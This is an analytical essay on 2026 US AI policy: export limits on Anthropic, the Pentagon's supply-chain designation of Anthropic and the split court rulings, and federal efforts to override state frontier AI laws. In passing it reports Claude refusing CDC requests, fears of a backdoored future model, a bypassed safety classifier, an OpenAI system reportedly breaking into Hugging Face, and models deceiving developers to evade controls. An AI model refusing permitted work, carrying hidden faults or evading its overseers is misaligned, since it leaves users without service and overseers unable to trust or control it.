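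Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The remedy would be to remove the group from the partner list. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off one foreign telecommunications firm when the government asked. Lutnick's letter mentioned military intelligence services, but Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries on its own, according to Axios.

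**Which other models can do the same thing?** Removing one model does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. Officials should therefore test how much more help the bypass gives an attacker than the best tools still available. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The company is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A common scale would help, but these companies have an interest in lenient scores, so the government would still need its own tests.

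Ninety minutes is very little time for a company to answer a charge that officials haven't put in writing. Such a short deadline might be justified if criminals were already exploiting the weakness, but nobody has reported that they were. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the export-control statute's public-notice process, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

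Officials should also consider a narrower restriction. Fable already sent blocked requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic might have sent all cybersecurity work to that model for a few days. But this would have relied on the same kind of classifier that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed, so a full pause could still be the right choice when the possible damage is very large.

Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". Officials told Anthropic they would lift it once the company had dealt with their security concerns, which gave its engineers no measurable target. A better order would name the weakness, the test the repair has to pass and the office that runs the test. It would expire on a fixed date unless officials renewed it with fresh evidence. The senators also asked for a way to appeal, which matters most when a company thinks there is nothing to repair.

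## Buying AI from a company that limits its use

A government needs a statute to restrict a developer's product, but when it is the customer, either side can refuse terms it dislikes. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't agree on two limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon went much further than ending the contract, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it broke the law.

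### How usage terms work

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, run separate software that detects and blocks them, or write a usage policy into the contract. The policy makes some uses a breach of contract even when the model would carry them out, but it doesn't prevent them.

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gives the public. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's August 27 ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the arrangement. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through other companies' platforms. Software on Claude Gov scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign-intelligence analysis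 and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two exclusions. It couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have had to learn about it from someone else, and then sue or decline to supply the next model.

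The Pentagon instead wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses", which leaves the limits to the law. The two approaches differ most where the law is old or doesn't address a use. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans, which lawmakers hadn't foreseen when they wrote the current rules. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about a person under rules written before machines could combine such records for the whole country.

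### From contract to ultimatum

The exclusions caused no trouble for most of 2025. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the dispute beyond GenAI.mil by ordering his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

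Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft language by email from December to early March. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the exclusions would have limited it little in the near term, and the main disagreement was over who decides how Claude may be used.

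Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

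Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company, and declared that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

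The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, quickly suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also cut off Claude within days. State Department officials explained their instructions with the words "[p]er POTUS".

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. The next morning Michael, who had written the memo justifying them, emailed Amodei new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

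### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. His January memo made the lawful-use clause standard, so any developer signing a new contract should have expected to accept it.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In an internal memo leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". OpenAI therefore seems to have obtained some kind of technical safeguard, though this description comes from an angry competitor. The judgment doesn't set out the terms of OpenAI's contract or any other rival's, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI gave up limits that Anthropic kept or worded them differently.

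The existence of other suppliers supports both sides' arguments. It suggests that the Pentagon's clause wasn't commercially impossible, but it also means that the Pentagon could replace Claude without punishing Anthropic.

### A military's need for control and a supplier's right to refuse

The Pentagon argues that a commander can't plan around a tool whose maker may object to the mission. Congress, the courts and elected leaders already limit what the military may do. If each supplier added its own rules, officers would have to check several companies' policies during a war, and people who don't answer to voters would be setting limits on national defense. After Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) criticized her in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for discounting the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior fellow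 at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda.

Michael gave examples to show that this was a practical worry. He said that in a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned another Pentagon supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Claude had also refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025.

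These examples are weaker than they first appear. An offer to grant exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban, though a phone call during a battle is a poor way to grant one. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline work it thinks its product can't do safely. A manufacturer can say its helicopter shouldn't fly in ice without trying to command the air force, and Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails. It offered the Pentagon an orderly exit, so the Pentagon never had to depend on a supplier it distrusted.

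The helicopter comparison fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic objected to surveillance partly over reliability, but also because it judged that some lawful surveillance would damage democracy. Elected officials have a stronger claim to make that judgment than a company does. This means the Pentagon needn't accept the exclusion, but not that a company which insists on it is dangerous.

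Both arguments are therefore compatible with the Pentagon buying from someone else. When the case reached oral argument, Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The Pentagon chose a rarely used supply-chain law instead. Its lawyers later said that ordinary methods wouldn't keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin answered that this concern wasn't in Michael's memo, and that the normal rules for barring contractors also cover subcontractors.

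### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made his determination under two statutes with similar names for the risk but different definitions of it.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
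| What officials can protect | The Pentagon's national-security systems | An agency's information-technology supply chain |
| Procedure | Consultation and a risk assessment; a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; notice to Congress | A similar written finding; advance notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which officials can postpone in an urgent case |
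| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026, with a permanent injunction | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both the D.C. Circuit and California on March 9. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that it needed two cases because challenges to designations under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, which generally can't be the first court to hear a company's other federal claims. The California case therefore also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic.

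### The California rulings

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked all these measures while the case continued. It restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before Trump's post. The Pentagon didn't have to use Claude and could still lawfully change suppliers. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

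Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in her final judgment of August 27. She first considered whether the government had retaliated against protected speech. Under the First Amendment test, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove it would have acted the same way without the speech.

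Government lawyers argued that a contract negotiation isn't protected speech. Lin replied that Amodei had been publicly debating how the state should use AI, a matter of great public concern. She relied on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

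The government said a quiet refusal would have led to the same designation. Lin found this unconvincing, partly because the exclusions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic clearances. She found no record of a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. The government also said in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have spared Anthropic from punishment.

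That last inference is a little too strong, because someone can worry about a supplier's secret conduct and still decide to trust it if it signs. But the filing does weaken the claim that the missing contract term alone explained the designation.

Lin held that due process required the Pentagon to tell Anthropic the factual basis for the designation and let it respond before acting. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. An earlier hearing could also have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The Pentagon tests each new version before deciding whether to use it.

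By the time of the judgment, the government had stopped defending the claim about real-time access. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training hidden faults into it. Lin considered this a risk with many software suppliers. Anthropic differed from the others because it had questioned the Pentagon and criticized its terms in public.

She also ruled under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or lack a reasoned basis. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. She read § 3252 as a law about covert attacks, so a company that openly insists on contract terms doesn't meet the definition.

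The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither he nor his staff discussed any. Regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He finished his memo one business day after Hegseth had publicly announced the result.

Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext, and Michael's friendly email of March 4 reinforced her view. She rejected a few of Anthropic's claims, including its argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also rejected one statutory claim against several agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because the record didn't show that they had made final decisions. In a separate order, she set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban and permanently blocked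 officials from enforcing them.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The judges also described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the determination, in a passage quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

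The April order decided what should happen until the court ruled on the case, though Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called it "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The court also agreed to hear the case quickly, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who sat on the panel that issued the order, later sided with Anthropic.

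The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists outside briefs supporting Anthropic from, among others, 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. It lists one outside brief supporting the Pentagon, from Thayer.

On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution. The ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that training changes how the product works, and that a supplier can therefore manipulate a product without meaning harm. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they said the definition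 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted by ETV Bharat.

This reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no access to a deployed model. The Pentagon can't easily reverse a restriction that Anthropic has already trained into Claude, so the majority could uphold the designation even though Michael's warning about a mid-operation shutdown no longer held up. Lin had described Anthropic's limits on military use as purely contractual. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a contract can forbid a use while training separately makes a model reluctant to help with it. The important question is whether Claude Gov would refuse a task that the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary.

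The majority thought it reasonable to fear that it would. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguity in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Lin had given similar evidence little weight because Anthropic resolved the CDC problem and didn't object to the operation that Michael cited.

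Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have done something less damaging than brand it a national-security threat. According to National Law Review, the court was skeptical because the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. The judges added that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. They accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

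The majority found no due-process violation, because the Pentagon had promptly explained the exclusion and let Anthropic contest it afterwards. It ruled that any failure to follow the statute's advance-notice procedure was harmless, Mondaq reports. The court also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

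Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She applied the familiar rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she read it as covering only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith.

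Contractors share her concern. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). National Law Review's analysis suggests that a software company might now be a supply-chain risk because it can send updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Officials would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that nothing less intrusive was reasonably available. But the court examined Hegseth's findings on those points so lightly that the requirement may not protect suppliers much.

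### How both rulings can stand

The courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a hostile motive. Section 3252 requires such a motive because it refers to an adversary who subverts a system, but in the majority's view, § 4713 does not. A designation can therefore be unlawful under § 3252 and lawful under § 4713.

The two rulings are also compatible in practice. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin stopped officials from extending the punishment to the rest of the government and to contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic therefore lost the Pentagon, the customer it was in dispute with, but kept the right to sell to others.

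The courts disagree on the constitutional question. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the designation, and that she couldn't assume a hearing would have made no difference. The D.C. Circuit thought a later opportunity was enough because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. Lin had relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision, which required notice before the Pentagon labeled the company Hesai a "Chinese military company".

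The courts disagree more sharply over retaliation because they drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of safety advocacy, and thought this showed that speech wasn't the problem. Lin thought the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating showed that it didn't really fear sabotage and had wanted to make a public example of the company.

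The timing gives the Pentagon some support. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he tied the threat to a contract term, so the refusal is a plausible cause of the designation. But the dispute had been in the news since January, and Michael cited Anthropic's conduct in the press in his memo as a reason the risk had increased. That makes it difficult to conclude that speech played no part.

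A failed contract negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the Treasury had to stop, or why a company that sells boots to the Army couldn't use Claude for its accounts. Lin's case included those wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the § 4713 exclusion. Her finding of retaliation is most persuasive for the wider measures, and the D.C. Circuit's view is most plausible for the exclusion.

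### Where the dispute stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Contractors will be hard to persuade of that, since many now wonder whether their own products qualify as risks.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an argument they could adopt. The court had not yet decided when Morse wrote on November 20, so the designation remained in force. Lin's permanent injunction in California also remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*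 reported no further action there after she granted it.

The Pentagon has sent contractors inconsistent signals about what they must do. Its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days of early March, and the department later worked toward a deadline of September 30. It has also asked contractors to certify that they don't use Claude. But Steptoe noted on October 19 that the Pentagon hadn't posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

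The legal advice differs in emphasis. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* tells defense contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. Mondaq's analysis says they have no duty to remove Claude or sign a certificate until a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing. A cautious contractor can follow both by taking these steps:

- list every use of Claude in Pentagon work, including use by subcontractors and inside other companies' software;
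- check its contracts for the standard supply-chain clauses and for any written direction about Anthropic;
- make a reasonable inquiry before certifying anything, and keep a record of it;
- check the contractor database regularly, and report any prohibited use it discovers.

The standard clause forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor may therefore still use Claude for unrelated commercial work, though it should be able to show that the work is separate. The clause leaves unclear whether a contractor must remove Claude from shared tools, such as accounting software used for both Pentagon and private projects. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon has also suggested that Claude can't run on certain systems even outside contract work, which may go beyond what the 2018 act allows.

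Civilian agencies are free to use Claude. Lin's judgment also cites news reports from April that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had told its staff weeks earlier to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such work with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

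## Overriding state AI laws or leaving them in place

The general rules that bind frontier AI developers come from the states, not from the federal government's disputes with Anthropic. A president who objects to a state law can ask Congress to override it (preemption), sue the state, join a suit that a company has brought, or attach conditions to federal grants. The Trump administration has tried all of these.

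### How three states came to write the rules

California's legislature passed the first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, it would have imposed a rigid testing regime, a "kill switch" and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

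In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which lets developers choose their own tests but requires the largest ones to publish their methods and follow them. Lawmakers had softened the bill by reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and letting developers with less than $500 million in revenue publish a simpler report, according to a California State Assembly committee.

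New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", so she signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to change it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, align the act with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois borrowed heavily from both states' laws for SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

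Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests". WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) also reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's people but 40 percent of its AI market. The laws cover any developer whose models people can use in those states, wherever the company is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer could avoid them by blocking users there, but publishing a safety plan is much cheaper than losing that market.

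The table compares the laws. Its sources are the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* and the law firm ZwillGen for SB 53, and the law firm Davis Polk for New York. In the table, "frontier developers" are companies above the 10^26-operation threshold, and the heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

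| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers | Published safety framework; a report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Jan 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Frontier developers | Similar framework; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosures filed with the state | $1 million, or possibly $3 million for repeats | Jan 1, 2027 |
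| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier developers | Similar framework and model reports; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency; yearly independent audit; disclosures filed with the state; whistleblower protection | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Jan 1, 2027; framework and audits from Jan 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | AI auditors | Registration and independence rules; an optional state credential | No duty on developers to buy an audit | Registration from Jan 1, 2029 |

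New York's maximum penalty is uncertain because two publications by the law firm Morrison Foerster give different figures. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts it at $3 million for repeat violations, but the later *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts it at $1 million per violation.

Either figure is small for these companies. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent. The state laws probably have more effect by making a company's promises legally binding. Illinois, for example, makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework.

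The incident rules are narrower than they look. In Illinois, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If nobody was hurt, a developer whose systems broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, would have to report it only if the damage was catastrophic (over $1 billion, for instance) or the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

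### Is there a patchwork?

The usual argument for preemption is that companies can't cope with a "patchwork" of state rules. Trump said in December 2025 that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you could forget it", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). None of the three frontier laws requires a state to approve a model. Illinois comes closest, because from 2027 a large developer must file a statement about its ownership and contacts, and pay a fee, before operating a frontier model there. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

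Industry groups often count state AI bills. The trade association CCIA found 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But most of that sum is the extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of the bills were unrelated to frontier safety, and many were about deepfakes or telling people when they're talking to a chatbot.

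Much of a frontier developer's compliance work overlaps across the states. The developer can publish one safety framework that satisfies the strictest state. It can also put the required facts about a new model in its system card, the document that developers usually publish with a release, because the Illinois act allows those facts to appear in a larger document. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard.

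Other duties repeat from state to state. If a developer learned of a serious incident on Monday morning, it would have to tell New York and Illinois by Thursday morning and California within 15 days. The same short description of the facts might satisfy all three, but the company would still have to send it to each state. California and Illinois also both collect confidential summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. Illinois doesn't accept a California filing in place of its own, and the duties in its act apply in addition to those under other laws.

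The main duties in the three laws don't seem to conflict. A company can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest deadline and paying for the Illinois audit. Conflicts do exist in other areas of law. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave the example of online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his argument that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. That is a fair point about AI law in general, but it applies much less to the frontier laws because of their revenue threshold.

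The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction than as a description of current law. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules under the RAISE Act, which may not match California's. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an order to speed up the auditing laws and have experts suggest stronger measures. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the ideas include placing auditors inside frontier companies and a government-verified kill switch. Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a kill switch two years earlier.

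### Where the companies stood

In 2024 OpenAI, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Anthropic criticized the first version, but after the bill was amended it told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI later sued to overturn state AI laws.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After he signed the law, Meta called it a positive step, while Andreessen Horowitz still objected to a state regulating how companies develop models.

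Anthropic didn't support every bill. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that the original RAISE Act was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. His criticism doesn't fit well with the charge that Anthropic uses state laws to burden startups. Both Anthropic and OpenAI praised the act when Hochul signed it.

By 2026 OpenAI's position on AI regulation had changed considerably since SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. In September OpenAI also backed California's two auditing laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Some of this change is because the later laws are milder, and OpenAI already published much of what they require. But that doesn't explain all of the change,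 because the Illinois law adds yearly audits that neither California nor New York requires.

Trade associations were less willing to change. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions without national standards to guide them. The Business Software Alliance opposed California's auditing laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. The California rules for auditors that the Alliance opposed could supply some of the standards that TechNet says are missing. But Illinois audits start in 2028 and California's registry was not due until 2029, although Newsom's order moves some of its deadlines up by about a year.

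### The moratorium and the December order

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to free developers from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Later that year Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal preemption, and Meta was among the companies lobbying for the moratorium, according to press reports.

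Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium that June in an essay in the *New York Times*. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology that might change the world in two. A moratorium without a federal plan, he wrote, would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard that could replace the state laws.

The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. That margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate champion, voted to remove it. But supporters clearly didn't have the votes to keep it.

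Trump then turned to the executive branch. Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Its members can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal rules override it, or that it is illegal for some other reason, according to the Justice Department memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. (The department created another task force in November 2026, but that one polices the misuse of AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports.)

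These arguments are hard to win against a frontier law. A state law must conflict with a federal rule to be overridden, and Congress has passed none on frontier safety. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states, so a burden on out-of-state companies isn't enough by itself to strike down a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force with airline deregulation, where Congress itself barred states from regulating prices and routes. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, told MS NOW that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws.

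The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funds from BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks. The condition applies only to money for purposes other than building networks, and courts generally expect Congress, not the president, to set the terms of federal grants. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois and California still passed their new laws the following year.

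### Colorado, Minnesota and Utah

The Justice Department's best-known case is against a 2024 Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which covers AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. xAI sued, and the department joined the suit. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a much weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

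The administration got most of what it wanted in Colorado, but its lawsuit may not have been the reason. Governor Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already delayed it once. No court ruled on the case, so it set no precedent against other states' AI laws.

The Federal Trade Commission acted even later. On July 1 it asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had replaced the law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

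In August the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of people, according to *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), from the left-leaning outlet Raw Story. This time it filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's opinion without making the government a party. Neither the Colorado law nor the Minnesota ban is a frontier safety law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a first court ruling from the task force's work as something to watch for.

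The administration had more success when it opposed a frontier AI bill in Utah by letter. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers and child-protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the letter helped to stop it. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

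A letter like this needs no legal authority, but it works only on politicians who care what the White House thinks. It would have had little chance of working in California, New York or Illinois, where Democrats control the government.

### From a freeze to a floor

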